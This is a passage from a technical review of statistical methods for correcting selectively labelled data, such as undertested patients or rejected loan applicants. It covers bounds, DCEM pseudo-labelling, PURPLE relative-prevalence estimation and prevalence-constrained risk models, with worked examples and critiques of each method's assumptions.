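The lending analysis shows what each multiple would imply but not which multiple is right. Researchers often start from the observed rate and ask how much worse the unobserved cases could plausibly be. Lenders have long made rough adjustments of this kind for rejected applicants. Older forms of sensitivity analysis instead limit how much hidden information could have changed the odds of being selected. Rambachan and colleagues think such limits are harder to judge when a past judge or doctor made the selection, though they show how to convert them into limits on δ(X).

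Data on a second outcome, known for everyone, can bound the rate of the true outcome. A bank may know whether a rejected mortgage applicant defaulted on a credit card, and a hospital may know whether an untested patient later fell seriously ill. The analyst assumes that this proxy disagrees with the true outcome equally often among tested and untested people with the same features. Suppose 40 of 1,000 untested patients later fell seriously ill, and the proxy was wrong for 6% of tested patients. It should then be wrong for 60 of the untested patients. If none of the 40 who fell ill had the disease, they account for 40 of the errors, and the other 20 errors are missed cases, so 20 people had the disease. If all 60 errors are missed cases, the 40 who fell ill also had the disease, which makes 100. The risk among the untested is therefore between 2% and 10%. A proxy affected by the same neglect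 is unsuitable. Medical spending, for example, is likely to be a worse guide to illness among people whom doctors rarely see.

Differences between strict and lenient decision-makers can also tighten the bounds. In one experiment in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), a method based on bounds outperformed one that assumed a single answer when the conditions for a single answer did not hold.

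*Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* tested what happens when analysts guess how strongly a hidden trait can affect decisions and outcomes. It fitted models to 165,055 bail cases and simulated whether each defendant would miss court with and without bail, so the truth was known. It then hid most of the defendants' features, keeping only age in one version, age and gender in another, and age, gender and previous missed hearings in a third. An older method lets the analyst assume that a hidden trait can double or triple both the odds that a judge requires bail and the odds that the defendant misses court. The resulting ranges often missed the truth, and they were about equally wide in all three versions, although much more information was missing when the analyst could see only age.

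The paper's own method, which is Bayesian, starts with a probability distribution over the strength of the hidden factor and gives less weight to values that fit the data badly. Its 95% bands covered the true results of the release rules in all three versions, and they were wider when more was hidden. The test favoured the method, because the simulated outcomes came from logistic models, the form the method assumes. The method also assumes that the hidden factor raises both the chance that a judge requires bail and the chance of missing court, so that judges react to real danger signs. Neglect can work the other way, as when a patient who cannot take time off work to see a doctor is less likely to get a test and may be sicker as a result.

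### The frontier between fairness and accuracy

Regulators often need to know whether a better model exists. Under US employment law, for instance, a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer equally well. Liu and colleagues (June 2026, revised October) describe each algorithm by its average loss in each of two groups and a measure of how unequally it treats them. An algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one.

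Missing labels make both the algorithm's position and the frontier uncertain. Liu and colleagues can bound the frontier without assuming anything about why labels are missing. Their bounds apply to yes-or-no outcomes when accuracy means the share of wrong decisions and fairness means statistical parity, an equal share of positive decisions in each group. Statistical parity doesn't depend on the true outcome, so the missing labels affect only the two error rates.

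Liu and colleagues check an existing algorithm by filling in every missing label with that algorithm's own decision. This assumes that the algorithm was right about every untested person, which is the hardest case for any alternative. If an alternative still makes fewer errors in both groups without increasing the disparity, it does so whatever the missing labels are. They prove that a single alternative of this kind exists whenever no way of filling in the labels would put the existing algorithm on the frontier, and they show how to construct it.

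Changing the decision for one kind of patient is certain to reduce errors only if the tested patients about whom the current rule is wrong make up more than half of all patients of that kind. Where doctors test only 30% of every kind of patient, no change can meet that standard. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients of one kind, none of whom the current rule flags, doctors tested 80 and found 60 ill, so the rule is wrong about at least 60. Flagging all 100 would be wrong about at most 40, the 20 healthy tested patients and the 20 untested ones, so it is certain to make fewer errors. If doctors had tested only 40 and found 30 ill, flagging everyone could make more errors than the current rule, because the rule might be wrong about as few as 30 patients and flagging might be wrong about as many as 70.

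With stronger assumptions, enough data would determine the frontier exactly (it is "point-identified"). Liu and colleagues show this for any measures of accuracy and fairness if labels are missing at random and there is overlap. Their main version also assumes that testing is unrelated to group among people with the same features, which would rule out much of the unequal testing at issue here. They note that a weaker version allows testing rates to differ by group if overlap holds within each group. Software and applications to real data are still in progress.

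### When wide bounds still settle a comparison

A range as wide as 3% to 73% doesn't always prevent a decision, because a decision often requires only a comparison between two policies. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* that much of the uncertainty is common to both policies. If neither policy would test a patient, both are right about that patient or both are wrong, so the patient's unknown condition cannot affect which policy is more accurate.

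Suppose doctors tested 300 of 1,000 patients. An algorithm would test 250 of the same patients, 55 of whom are ill, and 30 others. It would skip the remaining 50 whom the doctors tested, 5 of whom are ill. If a decision counts as correct when it tests an ill person or leaves a healthy one untested, the doctors' accuracy could be anywhere from 6% to 76%, and the algorithm's from 10% to 80%. The difference between them can be bounded more tightly, because they disagree on only 80 patients. On the 50 whom only the doctors tested, the algorithm is right 45 times and the doctors 5 times, which puts the algorithm 40 ahead. On the 30 whom only the algorithm would test, it could lose or gain up to 30. The algorithm is therefore more accurate by between 1 and 7 percentage points, whatever the condition of the untested patients.

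The answer depends on how much worse it is to miss an ill person than to test a healthy one. If it is ten times as bad, the algorithm could be worse than the doctors, because all 30 of its extra tests might find nothing while it misses 5 people whom the doctors caught. The choice of measure matters too, since Guerdan and colleagues prove that direct comparison does not narrow the range for precision. They also say that even the direct ranges tend to be uninformative without further assumptions.

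Guerdan and colleagues tried the method on about 48,000 synthetic records that preserve the averages and correlations of real data from a programme of extra care for high-risk patients. The existing policy combined doctors' judgement with an algorithm's score, and the alternative used the algorithm alone. They measured the share of patients left out of the programme who truly did not need it. Under an assumed limit on how much influence hidden information had, the direct comparison showed the algorithm alone doing worse in every patient group except White patients under 65. Calculating a range for each policy separately and then subtracting gave a clear answer only for patients aged 65 and over. Because the data were synthetic, they don't treat this as a verdict on the real programme. In simulations, they found that the wider, separately calculated ranges were more likely to contain the truth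 when samples were small.

Bounds can also support using an algorithm. In the real bail records, judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13% of all defendants missed a court date. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* compared the judges' decisions with rules that release everyone below a chosen predicted risk. Even after its Bayesian method allowed for unrecorded information, some of these rules would have released more defendants with fewer missed court dates. The uncertainty bands were wider for rules that differed more from the judges' practice, up to releasing nearly everyone or nearly no one, because the records contain less direct evidence about such decisions.

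## Simulated undertesting and methods that fill in the missing labels

Bounds give the range of answers consistent with a hospital's records, but a model that ranks emergency department patients must give each one a single score. Some methods produce these scores by filling in the missing labels. Nobody knows the true outcomes for untested people, so researchers check these methods by simulating undertesting. They either generate an artificial population, including who is ill, or use real records in which doctors tested nearly everyone. They then hide some of the outcomes, train the method on the remaining data, and evaluate it against the hidden outcomes.

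A simulation of undertesting can show that a method works when labels go missing in the way the researchers chose. A method that fails on this simple, known pattern of neglect will probably also fail on a real one. But the simulation cannot show that doctors follow a similar rule when they decide whom to test.

### Guessing, refitting and guessing again

A pseudo-label is a model's prediction used as a label in training. The usual method keeps only confident predictions and, as *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes, discards the rest for that round of training. The confident cases are unrepresentative, however. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), pseudo-labels above a 95% confidence threshold were right about 95% to 98% of the time, but they included too many clear skies and too few mixed ones, and added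 little information. In a hospital, the same rule would tend to drop patients with ambiguous symptoms.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, keep all patients in the training data by giving untested patients soft pseudo-labels. As in Elkan and Noto's method, an untested patient with a predicted risk of 0.30 counts as 30% positive and 70% negative. They call their method Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM). Disparate censorship is the unequal testing that Chang and colleagues defined in 2022, and expectation-maximization is a standard statistical procedure that alternates between estimating unobserved values and refitting a model to those estimates. DCEM needs data that show who was tested.

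1. Train a risk model, f, on tested people only.
2. Train a second model on everyone to estimate the testing probability, π, from a person's features and group. This model then stays fixed.
3. Give each person a provisional label, Q. For tested people Q is the test result, and for untested people it is the risk that f currently predicts.
4. Refit f on everyone, using the provisional labels and an extra term.
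5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the model stops improving.

The refit in step 4 minimises the sum, over all people, of

L(Q, f(X)) + Q × L(S, f(X) × π(X, G)).

Here L(a, b) = −a log b − (1 − a) log(1 − b) is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is smallest when the prediction b equals the label a. The first half of the objective pulls each predicted risk towards the provisional label. The second half compares the actual record with f × π, the predicted chance of a positive record, since a positive record requires both illness and a test. The group affects the objective only through π and is not an input to the risk model.

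### What the extra term does

An untested person has a record of 0, so the extra term becomes −Q × log(1 − f × π), which shrinks as the predicted risk falls. It therefore pulls the prediction below the provisional label, and the pull is stronger where testing was more likely. For someone with a provisional risk of 0.30, the value that minimises the objective is

| Testing probability | Predicted risk after the refit |
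|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.245 |
| 0.5 | 0.266 |
| 0.1 | 0.294 |
| 0 | 0.300 |

If 30% of people with certain features are ill, a model trained on records that count untested people as healthy predicts a risk of 24% where doctors test 80% of these people and 3% where doctors test 10%. Filling in the missing labels removes most of that difference. The extra term then lowers predictions for untested people more where testing was common than where it was rare, which counteracts any remaining tendency to predict higher risk for heavily tested people. Chang and Wiens prove that, for an untested person, this adjustment always grows with the testing probability.

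The proof covers one untested person with a fixed provisional label, but the model is also fitted to tested people. For a tested person who is ill, the extra term has the opposite effect, because it penalises a low prediction a second time. Suppose 100 people have identical features, 30 of them are ill, and the provisional risk of 0.30 is already correct. If doctors tested a representative 10 of them, the single score that minimises the objective for all 100 would be about 0.31. If they tested a representative 80, it would be about 0.42. In this example, heavier testing moves the score further above the true risk. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the fitted model offsets unequal testing, and it is not safe to read the scores as probabilities. The case for the extra term has to come from experiments, and in theirs Chang and Wiens measured how well the model ranks people, not whether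 its predicted risks were correct.

### A simulated clinic that neglects its sicker group

The simulation had two equally large groups and two features. Chang and Wiens drew 20,000 people each for training, tuning and final evaluation. In the setting they highlight, a quarter of the population was ill and doctors tested a quarter, but they tested the healthier group more. That group had an illness rate of about 17% and a testing rate of about 33%, while the other had an illness rate of about 33% and a testing rate of about 17%. The simulated doctors followed a fairly simple rule, while the boundary between ill and healthy people was wavy. Chang and Wiens repeated the experiment with 12 versions of that boundary and reported medians.

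DCEM reached a median AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 when the records were taken at face value. Training only on tested people, the simplest alternative, ranked people better than DCEM did, with an AUROC of 0.815.

DCEM's advantage was that it performed more evenly across the two groups. Chang and Wiens measured this by the area between the groups' ROC curves. An ROC curve shows, for every possible cut-off, the share of ill people a model flags against the share of healthy people it flags by mistake. The area is zero if the model works equally well in both groups. DCEM's median was 0.030, the smallest of any method. DCEM was also steadier across the 12 versions, with a lowest AUROC of 0.768, compared with 0.623 for a model trained only on tested people.

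A further set of runs in the same setting, in which DCEM's figures came out slightly different, separated the parts of the method and added stronger rivals:

| Method | Median AUROC | Worst AUROC | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in labels once, no extra term | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.063 |
| Fill in repeatedly, no extra term | 0.767 | 0.733 | 0.056 |
| DCEM | 0.791 | 0.763 | 0.031 |
| Tested people only | 0.808 | 0.623 | 0.052 |
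| Tested people only, with inverse-probability weights | 0.829 | 0.598 | 0.048 |
| Doubly robust method | 0.643 | 0.558 | 0.117 |

Filling in the labels only once hardly helped, because the first model was predicting labels for people unlike those in its training data. Repeating the process produced most of the improvement in ranking, and the extra term produced most of the reduction in the gap. This is evidence for the extra term, at least in this setting, but the term depends on a decent estimate of who gets tested. When Chang and Wiens strongly distorted the testing probabilities, either towards 0 and 1 or towards one half, the median gap rose to 0.051.

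The doubly robust method performed poorly, but the simulation's design makes this weaker evidence against the method. Testing in the simulation was close to all-or-nothing, so many testing probabilities were close to zero. Chang and Wiens cut off the extreme values to keep the estimates within range, and they suggest this may have introduced bias.

Weighting the tested people had the best median AUROC, but it did much worse than DCEM with some shapes of the disease boundary. A hospital cannot tell from its records which of the 12 cases its disease resembles, so a cautious one might accept DCEM's lower median for a better worst case. Among models from all the simulated settings with an AUROC between 0.825 and 0.875, the average gap was 0.028 for DCEM and 0.050 for training on tested people only, so DCEM did not simply trade accuracy for equality. Above 0.875, the two methods had similar gaps.

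The highlighted setting suits DCEM, which did best when doctors undertested the sicker group and tested at least half as many people as were ill. When they tested fewer than a third as many people as were ill (here, under about 8% of the population), DCEM did worse than other methods on both measures. When they tested three-quarters of the population or more, few labels were left to fill in. When they tested the sicker group more, the recorded labels already ranked people roughly correctly, so DCEM no longer outperformed the other methods, and at low testing rates its gap was larger than theirs.

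### What the other methods assume

Methods for imperfect labels existed long before DCEM, and Chang and Wiens compared DCEM with several of them. Each of those relies on an assumption that unequal testing violates.

| Method | Assumption or procedure | Why it fails here |
|---|---|---|
| Records at face value | Untested people are healthy | Some of them are ill |
| Group peer loss, for noisy labels | Within a group, label errors do not depend on features | Doctors choose whom to test by looking at features |
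| SELF, a semi-supervised filter | Discards labels that conflict with the model's averaged predictions, as if errors were unrelated to features | The errors cluster among people with the features that doctors overlook |
| SAR-EM, for positive and unlabelled data | Lets detection vary with features but treats a negative result like a missing test | It throws away confirmed negatives |
| Correction based on DragonNet, a neural network for estimating causal effects | Shifts each score by the estimated effect of group on testing | A healthy person's record is already right, so no shift is needed |

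SELF came closest to DCEM on equality, with a median gap of 0.034, but its median AUROC was only 0.677. Chang and Wiens favored the competing methods in some respects by using the true labels to find the best setting for group peer loss and by stopping SELF from discarding positive test results.

DCEM is most similar to SAR-EM, the guess-and-refit method that Bekker and her co-authors built for records with no confirmed negatives. *PUe* (2026), a more recent method in this family, rescales the weights on recorded positives but works with the same kind of data. A hospital that knows only who has a diagnosis has to use something like these methods, but one that also has negative test results would waste much of its information by ignoring them.

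Zhang (2025) proves in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* that if a developer leaves biased labels uncorrected and requires a model to be equally calibrated across groups on them, the model is necessarily miscalibrated between groups on the true labels. The model for groups A and B, for example, was calibrated on the records but understated B's risk far more than A's. Zhang proposes a different penalty during training, which reduced the difference in calibration by up to 7.2% across eight datasets.

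### Hiding labels in real sepsis records

Chang and Wiens also tried DCEM on 5,301 White and Black patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. They used 13 measurements from each patient's first three hours to predict whether sepsis would begin in the next eight. About 90% of these patients had the blood culture that sepsis definitions rely on, so Chang and Wiens treated the recorded outcomes as true. They then simulated undertesting with a rule that selected patients for testing based on breathing rate and blood pressure, using a different threshold for each racial group, and labeled everyone not selected as negative. They tried 11 versions of the rule, each weighting the two measurements differently.

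In the highlighted setting, four times as many people were tested as had sepsis, and one racial group was tested 1.5 times as often as the other. DCEM had a median AUROC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the true labels. The next best method, the DragonNet correction, reached 0.593. Training only on tested people did worse than DCEM this time, presumably because the patterns found in them applied less well to everyone else. Several other methods ranked patients worse than chance when the testing rule depended on both measurements, while DCEM's AUROC never fell below 0.584.

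Group peer loss (0.070) and the DragonNet correction (0.088) had smaller median gaps than DCEM (0.105). Training on the true labels produced a larger gap than DCEM did, so perfect labels would not have made the model work equally well for both groups.

This evidence is weaker than it might seem, even though it comes from real patients. Even with every true label, the model was only modestly better than chance, which makes it hard to tell good methods from mediocre ones, and the final test used only about 1,060 patients. The roughly 10% of patients without a blood culture were labeled negative by default, so the "true" labels contain some of the error under study. Chang and Wiens also excluded patients who developed sepsis later in their stay, which made the task cleaner than it would be in practice.

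The invented rule is also odd because its formula, as printed, makes a test more likely when a patient's lowest blood pressure is higher, although low blood pressure is the warning sign in sepsis. Chang and Wiens do not claim that the rule is clinically appropriate. It may be a harsh test of the methods, since it can hide the labels of very sick patients, but it provides little evidence about how doctors order blood cultures.

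### Where the simulated world is kinder than a hospital

Both experiments satisfy DCEM's main assumption by construction. In the simulation, illness depends only on features available to the model, testing depends on those features and the group, and tests are always accurate. In the sepsis experiment, the testing rule used two measurements that were also among the model's 13 inputs. Labels were therefore missing at random given the features and group, and no hidden reason for testing could distort the results. The comparison of methods thus partly measures which one was designed for data that meet this assumption.

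Real doctors also notice things that are never recorded in the data. When Schubert and colleagues simulated this, a model that was ideal for tested people had an AUROC of 0.38 among untested people, meaning it ranked ill people below healthy ones more often than not. Weighting by the model's inputs did not prevent this reversal. DCEM cannot correct for it either, because it learns about illness only from the same tested people.

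The method also assumes that two people with the same features have the same risk, whatever their group. The official code release, MLD3's *Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM)*, describes using variables "that we assume do not affect the outcome", such as protected attributes. This may be reasonable for race and a broken wrist, but it is doubtful for sex and heart attacks, where the same symptoms can carry different risks. In that case, a model that is not given the patient's sex will misestimate the risk for some patients even if every label is correct.

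DCEM also cannot learn about kinds of people who are never tested. When the testing probability is zero, the extra term has no effect, and the provisional label is whatever the model has extrapolated from other kinds of people. Repeating the procedure only reuses that guess. In the simulations, DCEM's performance fell more slowly than that of the other methods as overlap got worse, so it is a reasonable choice where testing is rare but not absent.

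In *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024) point out that labels may be hard to fill in when they are missing for an entire subpopulation. They propose making predictions only for patients who resemble those with known outcomes, rather than filling in the missing labels. One network estimates whether a new patient belongs to this group, and another makes the predictions. This did better than existing corrections on their synthetic and semi-synthetic data. The method suits a study that lost touch with a few participants. Applied to undertesting, it would withhold predictions from the people whom doctors already overlook. That is safer than giving them a confident wrong score, but it would not help find the missed cases.

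### A test by other researchers

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, October 2026) independently compared DCEM with other methods in a simulation of lending, where the lender learns whether an applicant repays only if the model's score for them clears a fixed threshold. Overlap fails completely because applicants below the threshold have no chance of a loan. In two versions of the simulation, DCEM's predictive loss still matched that of a model with every label, but its fitted parameters were further from the ideal ones than those of the paper's own method. The doubly robust method failed entirely.

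This is encouraging but not quite a test of DCEM as published. The true acceptance probability was always 0 or 1, so Valdrighi and his co-authors substituted the model's predicted chance of repayment. The risk model was also a simple logistic regression on a credit score, the applicant's race and a constant. With so few variables, a smooth curve fitted to accepted applicants may extend tolerably well to rejected ones. There is less reason to expect this with hundreds of medical variables.

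Filled-in labels are even riskier for measuring fairness. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the apparent rate of positives in a group equals the true rate plus the share of people without a label times the average error in their predicted labels. Suppose 10% of group A and 20% of group B are ill. Doctors leave 40% of A and 80% of B untested, and the predicted labels for untested people are right on average in A but 12.5 percentage points too low in B. This error lowers B's apparent illness rate by 10 points (80% of 12.5), so an auditor using the completed dataset would find a rate of 10% in both groups.

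## Corrections that use outside knowledge of the condition

Filling in missing labels works badly when the tested patients are a poor guide to untested patients. An analyst may still know something about the condition that doesn't depend on who was tested. For example, a certain injury may indicate domestic violence equally often in rich and poor patients, health statistics may show how common a cancer is, or a disease may always pass through a mild stage before a severe one. Analysts can use this knowledge to correct for the missing labels, but if they are mistaken about the condition, the correction will usually be wrong too.

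### Comparing two groups without knowing either rate

A health department that is deciding where to fund services for victims of violence may not need to know how many victims there are. It may only need to know whether violence is, say, twice as common in one group as in another. This ratio is called the relative prevalence. Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson (2024), in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, show how to estimate it even when the records cannot reveal the prevalence in either group. Their method, PURPLE, uses each person's symptoms, group and recorded diagnosis, and it rests on three assumptions:

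- Nobody without the condition has a positive record.
- Within a group, every true case has the same chance of a diagnosis, though that chance may differ between groups.
- People with the same symptoms have the same risk, whatever their group.

It follows that

P(S = 1 | X, G) = P(Y = 1 | X) × c(G),

where c(G) is the detection rate in the person's group. Comparing people with different symptoms inside one group cancels the detection rate and shows how risk changes with symptoms. Comparing people with the same symptoms in different groups cancels the risk and shows how detection differs. The overall level of risk remains unknown, but an error that multiplies everyone's risk by the same constant disappears when the analyst divides one group's average risk by the other's.

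Suppose the risk is 40% for people with a certain symptom and 5% for people without it. In group A, 20% of people have the symptom and doctors detect 80% of cases. In group B, 50% have it and doctors detect 40% of cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rate with the symptom | 32% | 16% |
| Recorded rate without the symptom | 4% | 2% |
| Recorded rate overall | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| True prevalence | 12% | 22.5% |

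According to the records, the condition is slightly rarer in B, with a B-to-A ratio of 0.94, but the true ratio is 1.875. PURPLE recovers the true ratio from the top two rows. In both groups, people with the symptom have a positive record eight times as often as people without it, so the method can score the symptom as 8 and its absence as 1. The average score is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4 in A and 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 in B, which gives a ratio of 4.5 / 2.4 = 1.875. The same rows show that doctors detect cases in A at twice the rate they do in B, but not whether the two rates are 80% and 40% or 60% and 30%.

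When there are thousands of symptoms instead of one, Shanmugam and colleagues fit a logistic regression for risk and a single detection rate for each group. They fit both together so that risk multiplied by detection rate best predicts the recorded diagnoses.

### Tests on simulated conditions and on partner violence

Shanmugam and colleagues tested PURPLE on diagnosis codes from real hospital visits by Black and White patients in MIMIC-IV. They simulated who had each of four conditions, including endometriosis and intimate partner violence, and then hid different shares of the cases in each group. Earlier methods, which estimate each group's prevalence separately, sometimes put the ratio of the two prevalences at more than four times its true value. Each of these methods overestimated or underestimated the ratio depending on how many cases were hidden. PURPLE's estimates stayed close to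 the true ratio throughout.

The simulated conditions met PURPLE's assumptions exactly, because risk depended on the number of suspicious codes in the same way for both groups and cases were missing at random within each group. The experiment therefore shows that the method can handle thousands of rarely used codes, but not that real conditions meet those assumptions.

Shanmugam and colleagues applied the method to real data on intimate partner violence, which doctors correctly diagnose in only about a quarter of cases, according to an estimate they cite. They used 293,297 emergency visits by women to a Boston hospital and about 15.4 million visits by women in a 2019 national sample. Each of their estimates compares one group with all the others in the same data.

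| Group | Data | Relative prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| On Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes | National | 2.44 |
| White | National | 0.82 |
| Living in the poorest quarter of zip codes | National | 1.16 |
| Living in the richest quarter of zip codes | National | 0.87 |
| Living in the centre of a large metropolitan area | National | 1.18 |
| Not legally married | Boston | 1.48 |

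The income figures are the best evidence that the correction helped. Recorded diagnoses showed no consistent trend with income, whereas the corrected estimates fell as income rose, which is consistent with earlier research on partner violence. That makes the corrected estimates more believable, but nobody knows the true ratios for these patients. The corrected estimates also apply only to women who went to an emergency department.

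The assumption that the same symptoms carry the same risk in both groups is less plausible for some comparisons. In the Boston data, insurance status was available only for patients on Medicaid or on Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65. The ratio of 2.65 for Medicaid therefore compares poorer patients with mostly older ones. A broken wrist may well be a sign of partner violence more often in a woman of 25 than in a woman of 80, and Shanmugam and colleagues acknowledge that the risk for a given set of symptoms depends on age.

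### What the checks on PURPLE can miss

Shanmugam and colleagues offer two checks on the assumptions. The first compares PURPLE with a more flexible model that lets each symptom's weight differ between groups. If the flexible model predicts recorded diagnoses better in new patients, at least one assumption is false. The second checks whether PURPLE's predicted diagnosis rates match the recorded rates within each group. Both checks would fail if, for instance, people with the symptom had a positive record eight times as often as people without it in group A, but only three times as often in group B. The partner violence data passed both checks.

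Some violations can't be detected from the recorded diagnoses, however. Suppose doctors in both groups detect cases with the symptom twice as often as cases without it. In both groups, people with the symptom would then have a positive record 16 times as often as people without it. Both checks would pass, and the estimated ratio would be 2.125 instead of 1.875. In simulations where detection depended on a feature, Shanmugam and colleagues found that PURPLE's errors were small but grew as the dependence became stronger. Its estimates also got somewhat worse as the share of false positives among the recorded cases rose from zero to 20%.

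They have a more reassuring result for the case where the group with the higher prevalence also has a higher risk at every combination of symptoms, always by the same factor. PURPLE then attributes that factor to better detection, so it understates how much worse off the group is. If people in B had 1.5 times the risk of people in A with the same symptoms, the true ratio in the example would be 2.81, but PURPLE would still estimate 1.875.

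Shanmugam and colleagues' proof doesn't support their conclusion that policymakers can be confident a group is worse affected if PURPLE finds that it is. Suppose that doctors detect 80% of cases in both groups, and that the risk is 40% or 5% in A, depending on symptoms, but half that in B, 20% or 2.5%. The recorded rates are then identical to those in the table for groups A and B, so PURPLE again estimates that the condition is 1.875 times as common in B, although it is slightly rarer there, at 11.25% against 12%. This case meets every condition of the proof, because A has both the higher prevalence and the higher risk given symptoms. The lower bound is therefore useful only to someone who already knows which group is worse affected.

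*Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021), an earlier version of the work, also applied PURPLE to about 448,000 comments on news articles. A comment was labelled toxic if most of its annotators called it toxic, and its group was the identity it mentioned. The estimated rates of toxicity were highest for comments that mentioned transgender, Black, Muslim or gay people. Among comments without a toxic label, those with the highest predicted toxicity had more votes for "toxic", which suggests that the model found some missed cases. But the assumption of no false positives is less plausible here than in medicine, since annotators may call a harmless comment toxic just because it mentions one of these groups.

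### Adding a known prevalence

If we know the overall prevalence, we can turn a ratio between groups into actual rates. In the example with the 1.875 ratio, suppose the two groups are equally large and 17.25% of the population has the condition. The prevalence is then 12% in A and 22.5% in B. Public health agencies publish overall figures for many diseases, and some research cohorts measure them directly.

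Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, build a known prevalence into a model that predicts each person's risk. Unlike PURPLE, the model needs to know who was tested. In return, it allows for unobserved confounding. It gives each person two scores:

risk score: r = β·X + Z

testing score: α × r + Δ·X

A logistic curve converts the scores into a probability of illness and a probability of being tested. Z is whatever the doctor could see that is not in the data. Because Z is part of the risk score, it affects both illness and testing. The number α sets how steeply testing rises with risk. The coefficients Δ capture every other reason doctors test some people more or less than their risk warrants, so a negative Δ for a group means that group is undertested.

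The data alone are consistent with a wide range of disease risks among untested people, so Balachandar and colleagues add two constraints. The prevalence constraint fixes the share of the whole population that has the disease. In their breast cancer study, 51% of the women had a mammogram and 3% of those were diagnosed with cancer, or about 1.5% of all the women. If the true prevalence is 2%, the remaining 0.5% must be among the 49% without a mammogram, whose risk is therefore about 1%.

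This determines the average risk among untested women but not which of them are at risk. The expertise constraint helps identify them by setting Δ to zero for some features, which assumes that doctors respond to those features only to the extent that they affect risk. Height, for example, is linked to breast cancer, and the data record whether each woman had a mammogram. If taller women have more mammograms and height affects testing only through risk, the difference in testing is evidence about how height affects risk, and that evidence comes partly from untested women.

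### The link to Heckman's correction

Heckman's correction for wages also has one equation for the outcome and one for whether anyone observes it. The unexplained parts of the two equations may be correlated, for example because something absent from the data makes a woman both more likely to work and better paid if she does. Balachandar and colleagues prove that their model reduces to his when the outcome is a number instead of a yes or no, the hidden factor follows a normal distribution, and a normal curve replaces the logistic one in the testing equation.

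In principle, Heckman's model can recover its parameters without further constraints, but it then relies on the assumed shape of the distributions, which is a weak basis for conclusions about people whose outcomes were not observed. Economists therefore usually look for a feature that affects whether the outcome is observed but not the outcome itself. The expertise constraint requires almost the opposite, a feature that may affect the outcome but influences testing only through risk.

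Balachandar and colleagues prove that fixing one parameter never makes estimates of the others less certain on average, and usually makes them more certain. They assume the fixed value is correct. If it is wrong, the other estimates can become more precise and still be wrong. In 200 synthetic datasets that satisfied the model's assumptions, each constraint generally made the estimates more accurate and more precise, but the expertise constraint didn't improve the estimate of how much the hidden factor varied.

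### Breast cancer in younger women

The case study used data on 54,746 women in UK Biobank who were 45 or younger at the start of a ten-year period. The British screening programme invites women between 50 and 70, so many of these women had a mammogram only if something prompted one. Balachandar and colleagues fixed the prevalence at 2%. They let race, deprivation, genetic risk and age affect testing directly as well as through risk, but assumed that height, age at first period and earlier breast biopsies affect it only through risk. The second assumption is easy to accept for height but harder for biopsies, because a woman who has had one may already be in regular contact with a breast clinic.

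Among women whose data had not been used to fit the model, 6.0% of the highest-risk fifth had a diagnosis, compared with 1.8% of the lowest-risk fifth. Among the untested women who later returned for a follow-up visit, 4.1% of the highest-risk fifth and 1.6% of the lowest-risk fifth had a cancer diagnosis in the later period. The model's AUROC was 0.63 in both sets of women, which is modest but similar to that of established breast cancer models that use comparable information.

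The follow-up result is valuable because it concerns women who appeared in the model's data only as untested. It tests only ranking, because later diagnoses can't show how many cancers went unnoticed in the first ten years. Women who return for a research visit may also differ from those who don't. A simpler model that counted every untested woman as healthy had an AUROC of 0.60 in the same follow-up group and separated the highest-risk and lowest-risk fifths by the same factor of 2.5, so the improvement in ranking was small.

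The prevalence constraint had a clearer effect on how estimated risk changed with age. Without it, the model estimated that breast cancer risk first rises and then falls between the thirties and mid-forties, contrary to medical evidence. Risk does follow that pattern among tested women, probably because the youngest women who have a mammogram tend to have a strong reason for it. Inverse-probability weighting produced the same false decline, whereas the constrained model's estimates rose with age.

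Balachandar and colleagues had also left family history out of the data to see whether the model's estimate of the hidden factor would reflect it. Among women in the top fifth on that estimate, 15.6% had a mother or sister with breast cancer, compared with 7.5% in the bottom fifth. The model also detected extra testing of women who would reach 50 during the study, which matches the screening policy. It estimated that women at high genetic risk had fewer mammograms than their risk warranted, plausibly because doctors didn't have the genetic results. The estimates for Black and Asian women suggested undertesting, but there were too few of these women to establish a difference.

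### If the prevalence or the experts are wrong

A small error in the assumed prevalence causes a large error in the implied risk among untested people. In the breast cancer data, raising the assumed prevalence from 2.0% to 2.2% increases the implied risk among untested women by about half. Balachandar and colleagues tried changes of this size in both directions, and the estimated effect of each feature stayed similar. Much larger errors would matter more. With an assumed prevalence of 4%, the implied risk among untested women would be about 5%, higher than among tested women. With 1.5%, untested women would have almost no cancer, which is nearly the same as recording them all as negative.

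The 2% figure came from national incidence statistics, which count only diagnosed cancers. For a disease that doctors often overlook, such a figure would be too low, and the correction would be based on an undercount. Analysts can give the model a range instead of a single value, which helps if they know roughly how far off the figure could be. Even an exact overall prevalence would not determine how the cases are divided between groups.

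The expertise constraint is most dangerous when it covers a feature that contributed to the neglect. For example, if doctors test poorer patients less often than richer patients with the same risk, but the analyst assumes that deprivation affects testing only through risk, the model will tend to underestimate poorer patients' risk. Balachandar and colleagues avoid this by leaving race and deprivation unconstrained, but this requires the analyst to know in advance which features might have led doctors to neglect someone.

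### Late diagnosis as evidence of delay

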